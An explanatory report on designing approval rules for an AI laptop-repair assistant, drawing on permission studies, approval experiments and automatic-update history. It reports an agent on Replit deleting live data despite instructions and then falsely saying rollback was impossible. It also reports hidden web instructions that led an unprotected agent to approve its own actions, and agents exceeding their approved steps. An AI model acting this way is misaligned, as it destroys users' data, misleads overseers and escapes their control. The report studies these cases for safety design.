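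A fix that an AI system composes itself can go badly wrong. The UT Austin slides describe an incident from July 2025 in which an AI agent was building software for the company SaaStr on Replit, a coding platform. Despite repeated instructions to change nothing, the agent ran a command that erased live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. No person had seen the exact change beforehand. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. One incident is little evidence of how often agents make such mistakes, and newer models are more capable. The incident is still a good reason not to let an agent judge whether its own commands can be reversed.

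A bad catalogue fix can fail on every device that receives it, while a bad composed fix usually harms only one. Catalogues are also incomplete. Microsoft calls quick machine recovery a "best-effort feature" that may not find a solution, and a fault caused by one family's unusual mix of programs may never get a published fix.

In some repairs, the diagnosis comes from a catalogue but the agent writes the changes. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that compare a failed computing job with a table of known failures, each listed with its error signature, cause and fix. In one case, a project to reconstruct images of a black hole failed twice because software packages were missing. The agent rebuilt them with the user's approval, and the third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. The developers want evidence that a type of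 repair works without human correction before they automate it, but they had not yet collected any user feedback on this.

Their approach suggests how a composed fix could come to need sign-off less often. If the same repair succeeds repeatedly under sign-off, a vendor can test a standard version and add it to the catalogue. Until then, a sensible default is to treat a composed fix one class more strictly than a catalogue fix with the same effects. Requiring sign-off for every composed fix would be excessive, because restarting a stuck print queue is harmless whoever wrote the command.

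### How published designs turn features into rules

*How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 review, examines in depth 21 works that propose or build ways for users to control agents' permissions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most fully documented tests for when an agent should ask. It describes a Microsoft Research prototype of the same name, an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files.

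Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user about actions in the "always" group, such as uploading a file, and carries out those in the "never" group, such as scrolling. For the "maybe" group, which includes clicking a button, a separate AI model considers four questions:

- Could the action affect the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complex to undo?
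- Does it affect data integrity, privacy or significant system state?
- Could it affect other people or outside organisations in an impactful way?

If any answer is yes, the user must approve the action. The model's instructions also tell it to require approval when unsure.

This test covers reversibility, blast radius and privacy, but it leaves out urgency and the source of the action. It suits web browsing, where most actions are clicks and scrolls. On the family laptop, almost every repair changes significant system state, so the test would barely distinguish between the fixes, and the assistant would ask about at least five of the six.

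The evaluation gives limited evidence about the approval test. Mozannar and colleagues ran 24 adversarial scenarios, such as web pages with hidden instructions to leak security keys, and none of the attacks succeeded. But the agent also worked in an isolated environment without the user's passwords, so it's unclear how much the approvals contributed and how much the isolation did. When the developers turned the protections off, hidden instructions could make the agent log into its own control page and approve its own actions.

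In a separate study, 12 people used the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Two thought the number of approvals was right, and two preferred more than strictly necessary. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Neither evaluation involved repairs or measured how often the test selected the right actions for approval.

Other designs put their rules in a fixed order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions by reversibility and impact and uses the order "deny", "allow", then ask, citing the coding agent Claude Code as an example. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses "never", "ask" and "allow" rules and applies the strictest one that matches.

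The difference matters when rules overlap. Suppose the family allows the assistant to clear temporary files, but wants it to ask before deleting anything. The assistant clears the files if "allow" rules take priority over asking, but asks first if the strictest rule wins. Giving "allow" rules priority makes exceptions easy, but a carelessly broad rule can let a harmful fix through. Following the strictest rule is safer against such errors, but the family can't exempt temporary files without rewriting the rule about deletion.

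*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* supports its design with four worked cases, from bank lending to hospital triage, but does not test it with users. Errico lists requirements that a product must meet but reports no experiment. Yan's study is the most direct test. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information. That group blocked the seven actions 20.1 percentage points less often than a group that was asked to approve each action individually.

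The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, 148 excessive actions went through, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. Classifying actions correctly achieves little if the person approves the wrong ones.

Software must also recognise these features correctly. Yan had an AI model label 100 tools by their consequences, using only the tools' descriptions. The model's main label matched human judgement for 90% of the tools, but its full set of labels matched for only 69%. Some of the tools were deliberately difficult, so accuracy on ordinary tools may be higher.

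### The six laptop fixes in four classes

Fixes fall into four classes. The assistant makes an "automatic and silent" fix without a notification, but still logs it. It tells the owner about an "automatic with notice and undo" fix afterwards and keeps a tested way to reverse it. It makes a "sign-off required" fix only after a person with the right authority approves it. It can't make a "never" fix even with approval, although a person can still do it by hand.

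Microsoft offers a similar choice for recommended repairs in Windows: run them silently, run them and notify, ask first, or don't run them. The owner picks one setting for all such repairs, whereas the table below gives each fix its own class. The table assumes the assistant uses catalogue fixes wherever they exist.

| Fix | Class | Deciding feature | Where designers would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
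| Clear temporary files | Automatic and silent | Reversibility: programs can recreate most of these files | Some would skip recent files, in case someone has edited an attachment there |
| Install the security patch | Automatic with notice and undo | Security urgency | Some would ask if the patch has no undo or removes a feature |
| Roll back the printer driver | Automatic with notice and undo | Source: the vendor has already tested the older version | Some would ask if the older version lacks a security correction |
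| Change the network settings | Sign-off required | Blast radius: every program that uses the internet could lose its connection | Some would proceed if the laptop can restore the old settings by itself |
| Remove the game add-on | Sign-off required | Change of function: the son installed it on purpose | Some would remove it at once if it is on a vendor's list of known malware |
| Reset the laptop | Never | Reversibility: a reset erases three people's files | Some would allow it with a verified backup and everyone's agreement |

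One safeguard may not be enough when a fix changes the network settings. If the laptop restores the old settings when the connection fails, the family won't be cut off. But if the new server works and doesn't block adult sites, the connection won't fail, and the father's filter will stop working without anyone noticing. The request for sign-off should therefore go to the father.

The "never" class is the most debatable, because it prevents the assistant from helping even when the owner clearly wants a reset. Zhang and colleagues found some demand for such a class. Their annotators said they would want to carry out 23.9% of the collected phone actions themselves, although the participants who recorded those actions had been looking for worrying ones. The class also protects against false approvals. Errico notes that attackers can forge approval prompts or show the user something other than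 what will run. Neither attack can trigger a reset if the assistant has no means of performing one. The assistant can still prepare the backup and explain the steps.

### When harmless steps add up

Classifying fixes one at a time has a serious weakness, because acceptable actions can combine into a harmful one. In Errico's example, an agent is allowed to read customer records and send email. If it reads the records and then emails an outside address, it may have leaked them, even though each action was allowed.

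The same thing can happen on the laptop. On Sunday, the assistant automatically rolls back the printer driver, because the change can be undone from a restore point (a saved copy of the system's settings). On Monday, the disk is still nearly full, so the assistant silently deletes old restore points, which don't contain anyone's documents. On Tuesday, the mother finds that the scanner has stopped working and clicks "undo", but the restore point is gone. Each fix met the conditions of its class, but together they made an irreversible change without sign-off.

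Asking about every step might not help. The mother could easily have approved both fixes, because each looks sensible by itself. Approving a whole plan in advance is better, but only if the agent keeps to it. Mozannar and colleagues often found that their agent did more in a step than the step's description implied.

Errico proposes checking each action against the user's original request and everything the agent has done in the session. But repairs can be weeks apart, and the vendor's update service may make some of them, so the laptop would need one shared record of all changes. The UT Austin slides recommend checking immediately before execution that nothing relevant has changed since the approval. This would catch the problem if the restore points disappeared before the driver rollback, but not if they disappeared afterwards. To cover that case, the assistant needs a rule that no automatic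 fix may delete anything the owner might still need to undo another fix.

Specific rules cover only the combinations a designer has foreseen. For the rest, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* relies on its nested barriers, which limit the total damage whatever the sequence of actions. On the family laptop, the most useful barrier is a backup that the assistant can't alter or delete. It would protect the family's files against combinations nobody foresaw, but it couldn't retrieve private data that had already left the laptop.

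## Do people catch bad fixes when they are asked?

Requiring approval protects a device only if the approver refuses bad fixes, and people approve many of them. The clearest measurement comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor paid to take part in a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

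The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's approval classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not vary with the length of the session.

The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. So both stopped 137, and both missed 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). These testers added little as a second check because they stopped only about 5% of the commands the classifier missed.

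Asking about the family's printer driver is justified only if people catch about 28% of bad fixes, and the testers caught far fewer, even when fresh. If people catch only 5%, asking is never the best choice, however likely the driver is to be right.

The calculation also depends on how often an approver refuses good fixes. Anthropic doesn't give that figure for the testers, but says Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless commands at about the same rate, after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one.

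Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. This omission affects the comparison between the testers and the classifier, but not the testers' 13.6%.

### What people approve in ordinary use

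Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Approving so many prompts isn't necessarily careless, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. Users clearly read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but they may reject a sound plan because they changed their minds, so the rejections don't prove that they catch errors.

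Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to make a decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Incident reports leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

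Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky their work was, and an AI model graded the harm.

### Would owners do better on their own devices?

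The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so the mother would probably read a request that mentioned her photographs more carefully than they read theirs. Her assistant would also ask much less often than a coding agent does, so the 17% from early in a session is a closer match for her than the 5%.

Other differences suggest that the mother would do worse than the testers, who were professionals reviewing a clearly dangerous command. She can't read driver commands, and a bad driver rollback looks just like a good one. The catch rate for ordinary owners is therefore still a guess, but it probably falls over a session for anyone who sees a long run of harmless requests.

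People may approve an agent's actions without close review even when mistakes could cause serious harm. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action.

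Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show cause. Still, there is little reason to expect that warning owners about bad fixes will make them approve fixes carefully.

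People are much better at noticing visible failures than hidden ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident.

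An owner who approves a fix beforehand sees only a proposal and can't yet tell whether the fix will fail. For reversible fixes, it may therefore work better to ask afterwards, when anyone in the family can answer "Is the printer working now?" That question wouldn't reveal a silent failure, such as the loss of the father's filter for adult sites.

### Android permissions and Vista's prompts

Researchers found similar problems long before AI agents. In 2012, Android showed users the permissions an app requested before they installed it, and they could cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. In the laboratory group,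 42% didn't know the permissions existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers.

A notable minority noticed the permissions and understood them reasonably well. A few alert people can warn an app's other users, for example in reviews. A fix that an agent creates for one laptop has no other users, so nobody can warn the owner.

Windows Vista interrupted people more forcefully, with a feature called User Account Control that made them confirm that they wanted to install software or change important settings. Computerworld called it one of Vista's most hated features. *User Account Control*, a 2008 post by the Windows developers, discussed whether everyone just clicked "continue".

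Microsoft responded mainly by reducing the number of prompts. OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control* reported from the company's data that the number of programs causing prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, and the share of sessions with a prompt from 50% to 33%. Windows itself caused 40% of the prompts, and Microsoft cut those in Windows 7. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows 7 by default asked only when a program tried to make changes, and no longer when users changed Windows settings themselves.

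Some of the prompts that disappeared were about repairs. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists tasks that even standard users, who lack administrator rights, could do in Windows 7 without a prompt, including installing updates and drivers from Windows Update and resetting the network adapter. These were catalogue fixes or standard repair steps, so a person's approval added little. The published figures count prompts but don't show whether people judged the remaining ones any better.

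Habituation is a declining response to something repeated. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues showed people security warnings inside a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. This suggests that habituation begins well before the fiftieth prompt and isn't simply laziness. A changing design can keep the mother looking at a request, but it doesn't explain what a driver command will do.

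### Letting software predict the answer

If people tire of prompts, software could learn what they usually approve and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea for requests to share personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could share it always, share it this once, refuse this once, or never share it. In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the assistant asked for data that the task didn't need.

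Of the participants, 97% agreed at least once to share unneeded data, even though every question included a warning to be careful. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and still did so about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. People can therefore approve a request even when they recognize that it is unnecessary.

The assistant's mistakes made participants less willing to give it standing approval. When the screen showed only necessary data, 17.2% of them never chose "always share". When it also showed unneeded data, 25.6% never did. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because only a quarter of the questions contained mistakes, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share". But the proportion who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%, which fewer chances can't explain. The researchers interpret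 the results as a loss of trust, although they measured permissions in imagined situations rather than trust.

The prediction software matched people's standing choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time in the quarter or so of cases where it was most confident. Using its predictions would spare people many prompts, but the software learned from participants' choices, so it also learned to share too much.

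Predicting the owner's answer would work badly for repairs, because a program that answered "yes" to every prompt would match Claude Code's users 97% of the time and never stop a bad fix. Prediction makes sense for matters of taste, such as when to restart, but the system should use test results to judge whether a driver will work.

### Which changes to the request have people tested?

The best evidence on what an approval request should show comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They split 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Each volunteer ruled on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor an ordinarily named file built from the raw invoice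 rows.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

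Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen added a plain statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This seems to have helped further, but the groups were small. The adjusted difference from the log screen could be from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 more. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each screen.

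People using even the plainest screen did far better than Anthropic's testers. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed. Also, half of the requests in Hossain's study were bad, which probably kept people suspicious. Bad fixes are rare on the family laptop, so the mother will have less reason to be on guard.

Fuller screens also lead people to refuse more good fixes and take longer to read. In the printer example, moving from the short description to the best screen would prevent about 1.5 more minutes of harm per request, but it would lose about 1.2 minutes through refused good fixes and 0.3 through extra reading, leaving almost no net gain. For a fix that could do much more damage, such as one that erases files, the fuller screen is clearly worth having.

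*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with every routine request using some of it up. A reviewer can read each of five requests but is likely to keep clicking "approve" by the three-hundredth. On this view, a stricter approval threshold can make a device less safe, because the extra requests leave less attention for a dangerous one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that attackers could exploit this by deliberately wearing approvers out.

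The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this account. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with 48 people who supervised simulated agents. A few well-placed checks during a task, instead of one at the end, cut the total time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. The experiment didn't measure how many mistakes people caught. It also had no group that approved every step, so it is stronger evidence for timing checks well than for having fewer of them.

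The laptop assistant could collect its non-urgent requests and present them once a week. The owner would still need to approve or reject each fix separately, or else they could approve a bad one along with the good ones.

Programmers can preview a change by inspecting a "diff", which shows the old and new versions of a file with the changes marked. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands. This doesn't prove that previews work, because careful people may be more likely to read diffs. For a household, the equivalent would be a list of the files that a clean-up will delete, or a setting's old and new values.

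A readable log helped Hossain's participants, but more information about an agent's work doesn't always improve judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research agent. The last study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

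A log is also useful after the fix because it shows what to undo. Only 20% of the developers surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. A household is even less likely to read a long technical record, so the assistant should list the most important changes first.

### Which changes are only recommended?

**A statement of how to undo the fix** seems sensible, but none of these experiments isolated its effect. It could make people approve more readily, which would be reasonable if the undo works but dangerous otherwise. The request should therefore include this statement only if the vendor or the assistant has tested the undo.

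In Hossain's design, approval applies only to the exact action the person reviewed, and the system checks again if any detail changes. Suppose the mother approves going back to last month's driver, and the vendor then withdraws that version. The assistant can't use her approval to install the version before it. The experiment tested whether seeing the exact action helps people, but not what cancelling an outdated approval adds. Unlike most other measures, cancellation works even if the approver wasn't paying attention.

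Standing approvals should expire and be easy to withdraw, because people who tire of prompts tend to make them too broad. Anthropic says 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover practically any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions and that nothing systematically narrows them again.

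Permissions are often hard to withdraw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception. When the reviewers tried it in mid-2026, old sessions kept their access to a folder. As far as the reviewers could tell, users could permanently remove that access only through the operating system's own controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

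An expiry date would limit the damage from a forgotten permission. Six months might suit a household, since monthly renewals would become another prompt to click through. A failed fix is also a natural time to offer to withdraw the permission. If the assistant rolls back a driver under a standing approval and the scanner stops working, it should ask whether the owner still wants to allow such fixes.

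**A safe default when nobody answers.** Experiments on approval generally measure the answers people give, so the rule for what to do when nobody answers is based on argument rather than experiments. *How Agents Ask for Permission* lists "failing closed" among the established principles of security, which means that a system blocks an action if it can't get a decision. For a repair, this means the device stays as it is.

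Refusing by default can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Hossain's team also built software that blocked an agent's action whenever evidence about it was missing. When the software's records were incomplete, the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

When a request's deadline passes without an answer, the assistant can only make the fix or do nothing. For the printer driver, making the fix has the higher expected value. But if the assistant can go ahead without an answer, it never needed approval, and the request only gave the owner time to object. It is more honest to decide in advance which fixes may proceed without an answer and put them in the "automatic with notice and undo" class. If a fix needs approval, the request should lapse when the owner doesn't answer.

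When a fix is urgent, the assistant needs an alternative to waiting for an answer. It can apply a stopgap, such as blocking the add-on's internet access, and then ask another person who has authority to decide. Sending the first person the same request every hour would only teach them to dismiss it. It also helps if unanswered requests expire, because someone who finds Sunday's request on Thursday may otherwise approve a change to a laptop that has changed since.

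With these recommendations, the father might receive the following request about the network settings:

> Do you want to change the server that this laptop uses to look up website addresses? Pages should load faster. Your current server blocks adult sites, and the new one doesn't. For 30 days, you can change back with one click. If you don't answer by Friday, nothing will change.

A typical prompt would show him a command containing two numerical addresses. The sentence about adult sites is the most useful part of this version, but also the part the assistant is most likely to get wrong, because it requires information about what the current server does. If the assistant lacks that information, the request should make that clear. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead the approver, and they propose testing whether people notice such mistakes.

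### Consent and accountability

Someone who defends sign-off can accept all these figures and still object that catching errors is only one reason to ask. The laptop belongs to the mother, and she may want to decide what happens to it even if she decides badly. Wang, Li and Tian make the related argument that some facts about what a person wants are missing from anything the agent can read, so no model can work them out, however capable. A classifier might recognise every dangerous command and still fail to predict whether the son would miss his game add-on.

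This is a strong argument for asking people about their wishes, but a weaker one for the prompts they see today. Consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to, and only 3% of the Android users surveyed in 2012 could answer three questions about the permissions on their own phones. A mother who clicks "yes" to a command she can't read has formally given permission without making a choice about her scanner.

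People can also keep control without approving each action. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt their agents more often. An owner who can stop a fix, undo it and withdraw a standing approval has real control over the device. Those powers don't help if a fix is irreversible or runs while the owner is asleep, so the consent-based case for requiring approval is strongest for such fixes.

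A recorded approval shows who agreed to a fix, which helps people work out what went wrong. But a vendor could also use the record to blame the owner, which would be unfair given that 86% of professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that summaries of an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability", because they don't help people check the work well enough.

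A fairer arrangement would divide responsibility by what each party could know. The vendor would be responsible for whether the fix works, and the owner's approval would cover only the consequences that the request stated plainly. This requires the log to keep both the exact request the approver saw and their answer.

The same division can guide what the assistant asks. Most owners can't tell whether a command is safe, so that should be left to tests, backups and classifiers. The assistant should instead ask the son whether he still wants the add-on, since only he can answer that and he doesn't need to understand any commands to do so.

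## What did automatic updates on personal devices teach?

Most fixes on personal devices are already made without anyone's approval. Browsers, phones and PCs install their vendors' updates by themselves, and vendors and customers have argued for more than two decades about how far this should go. The history of these updates shows how security and owners are affected when approval is no longer required, and when some of that requirement is restored. It can't show how well an AI agent composes a repair, because updates are catalogue fixes.

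### Where an update can stop and ask

An update has up to six steps, and a designer can ask for approval at any of them.

1. The device checks the vendor's server for a newer version. Users of Windows 95 had to do this themselves by visiting a website, so anyone who forgot got nothing.
2. It downloads the files. Asking here makes sense on a mobile connection with a data limit.
3. It verifies the vendor's digital signature. The owner's decision here is whose signatures to accept, which matters to a hobbyist who wants another developer's version of Android.
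4. It installs the new files. This is the last point at which the owner can refuse the change.
5. It restarts, if the update needs it. Asking here lets the owner choose the moment.
6. It rolls back to the old version if something goes wrong. By now the owner can see whether the device works.

*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) describes four Windows 7 update settings that put the user's approval at different steps. Windows could install updates automatically, download them and wait, announce them without downloading, or do nothing until the user ran the update program. By default, it installed waiting updates automatically at 3 a.m. or when the computer was next on. If an update needed a restart, a ten-minute countdown began. The user could postpone the restart by up to four hours at a time but couldn't cancel it, which made this a weaker veto than level 6 of Sheridan and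 Verplank's scale.

Vendors now make different choices about which steps to leave to the owner.

| | Installation | Restart | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Automatic | When the user reopens the browser | No ordinary way to keep an old version |
| iPhone | Automatic overnight, unless the owner has turned this off | Part of the overnight installation | Apple soon blocks older versions |
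| Google's Pixel phones | Automatic, into a spare copy of the system | When the owner chooses | Automatic if the new version doesn't start |
| Windows 11 | Automatic, unless the owner has paused updates | Outside the owner's usual hours, or sooner on request | The owner can remove many updates |

Chrome comes closest to updating silently. It checks for updates every few hours and installs them in the background, and it has no ordinary setting for refusing them. The user controls only when to reopen the browser, the one step that interrupts them.

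Apple delays automatic updates. Craig Federighi, its head of software, told a customer in 2022 that Apple first offers a new version of iOS to people who look for it in their settings, then sends it to phones with automatic updates one to four weeks later, after receiving feedback. This is a form of staged rollout, in which a vendor updates a small group of devices first and widens the group if nothing breaks. A vendor that skips this precaution can break many machines at once, as the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

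A Pixel phone switches back to the old copy of its operating system if the new one won't start. This works only for failures the phone can detect, so the phone keeps an update that starts normally but removes a feature the owner liked.

### Do automatic updates get patches installed faster?

The best-known comparison of browser updates is *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), by Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich. They used Google's web server logs to see which browser versions people were running. Three weeks after a release, 97% of active Chrome users had the newest version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera.

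Firefox found updates automatically but asked before installing them, while Opera's users had to download and reinstall the whole browser. Sparing users the manual reinstall therefore seems to have mattered much more than updating without asking them. The comparison is imperfect because each browser attracted different people, and Google had an interest in the result. Still, with hundreds of millions of users, a 12-point gap between Chrome and Firefox means many unprotected browsers.

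Updating on Windows followed a similar pattern. Automatic installation became the default in 2004 with Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP. Wash and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which 90% of computers with Service Pack 2 were fully up to date, against 5% of those still on Service Pack 1. Some of that difference arises because everyone still on Service Pack 1 had already failed to install a major update. By 2011, 66% of all Windows users were fully up to date, and 84% had at least one of the three latest updates. These measurements are more than a decade old, and updating has become more automatic since.

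It is important to install patches quickly because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Wash and colleagues cite research finding that attacks on a previously secret flaw increase by a factor of 2 to 100,000 once it becomes public.

The standard example is WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw WannaCry used on 14 March 2017. WannaCry appeared 59 days later, on 12 May, and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The UK's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. Computers with the March patch were safe from this method of spreading.

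WannaCry is strong evidence for installing security patches within weeks, but weaker evidence for taking that decision away from home users, because its best-known victims were organisations whose IT departments controlled the updates.

### Owners who didn't know what their computers were doing

Wash and colleagues studied how automation affects owners' understanding. They recruited 37 graduate students without technical training, who brought in their own Windows 7 laptops. The researchers interviewed and surveyed the students and copied the laptops' update logs, which covered six months on average, so that they could compare what each person believed, what the person wanted and what the laptop had done.

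Twenty-eight of the 37 participants misunderstood something about their own updates, most often the automatic setting. Fourteen thought Windows only notified them of updates, but it was also installing them. Four thought they had turned automatic updates off but hadn't, and two thought automatic updates were on when they were off. One participant said that urgent updates were important and thought her laptop updated itself, but her automatic updates were off.

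People were also wrong about their own habits. Of the 22 who said they installed updates at a convenient moment, eight never did and left it to Windows. Another six usually interrupted their work to install updates at once. Better explanations of the software wouldn't correct this sort of mistake.

Altogether, 21 people had laptops that didn't do what they wanted. This was good for security in 12 cases and bad in nine. The 12 included people who wanted to delay updates indefinitely or turn them off but hadn't managed to. If Microsoft had made the settings easier to use, those 12 laptops would have become less secure and the other nine more secure.

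Confusing settings protected people only by accident, and they left three participants who wanted automatic updates with almost none. A clear setting with a safe default would have helped those three and let the others make a real choice. The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the balance of 12 to nine is weak evidence about Windows users in general.

The researchers suggest that automation itself caused some of the confusion, because people learn how a system works by making decisions in it. Windows automates nearly all the decisions, so its users get little practice for the few that remain. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of users who made more decisions. The family with the AI maintenance assistant could have the same trouble. If the mother gives a standing approval for security patches in January, she may well believe by June that the assistant asks her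 each time. A short monthly notice of what it has installed would correct that belief without asking her to decide anything.

### How one bad update spoils the next

*Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) examines why people refuse updates when they have a choice. It also draws on interviews with 37 Windows 7 users, who match the other study's sample in age, sex and recruitment. They are almost certainly the same people, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

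The interviews suggest that people judge an update by the previous one. Apple's iTunes 11 removed a navigation bar that users relied on, and several participants became wary of every later iTunes update. One of them could no longer manage her old iPod after an update and began refusing them all. None of the participants connected iTunes with security, yet an earlier version, 10.7, had patched 163 vulnerabilities, most of them in the part of the program that displayed web pages from Apple's store.

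Updates that seemed pointless also put people off. Many participants didn't know what Java was, although other programs on their computers needed it. Java had four security updates in six weeks in early 2013, and the frequent requests made some people angry enough to ignore them or delete Java. Only 6% of Windows computers had the latest version, according to figures the paper cites. Participants also saw no reason to update Adobe Reader, since it already opened their documents.

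Vaniea and colleagues relied on what people remembered, and they don't report how many refused a security patch because of an earlier experience. Their finding still suggests a harm that most calculations omit. In the expected-value formula, r is the share of good fixes that the owner refuses, and a bad update raises r for later updates. A vendor that counts only the time people spend learning a new layout will underestimate the harm of changing it.

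As a remedy, the paper proposes separating security patches from other updates. It cautions that this won't help unless people can see the separation, because all updates look alike to most users.

In 2023, Apple began releasing some urgent iPhone security fixes separately from regular iOS updates and let owners remove them. One fix that July stopped some websites from displaying properly. Owners could remove it without changing the rest of their system.

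### Windows gives back some control

Windows for home users has tried both leaving updates to the user and installing them automatically. Windows 95 users got updates from a website, and each later version automated more of the process. Windows 98 announced critical updates, Windows ME could download and install them, and Windows Vista automatically installed recommended updates as well as important ones. Throughout, users could turn automatic updates off.

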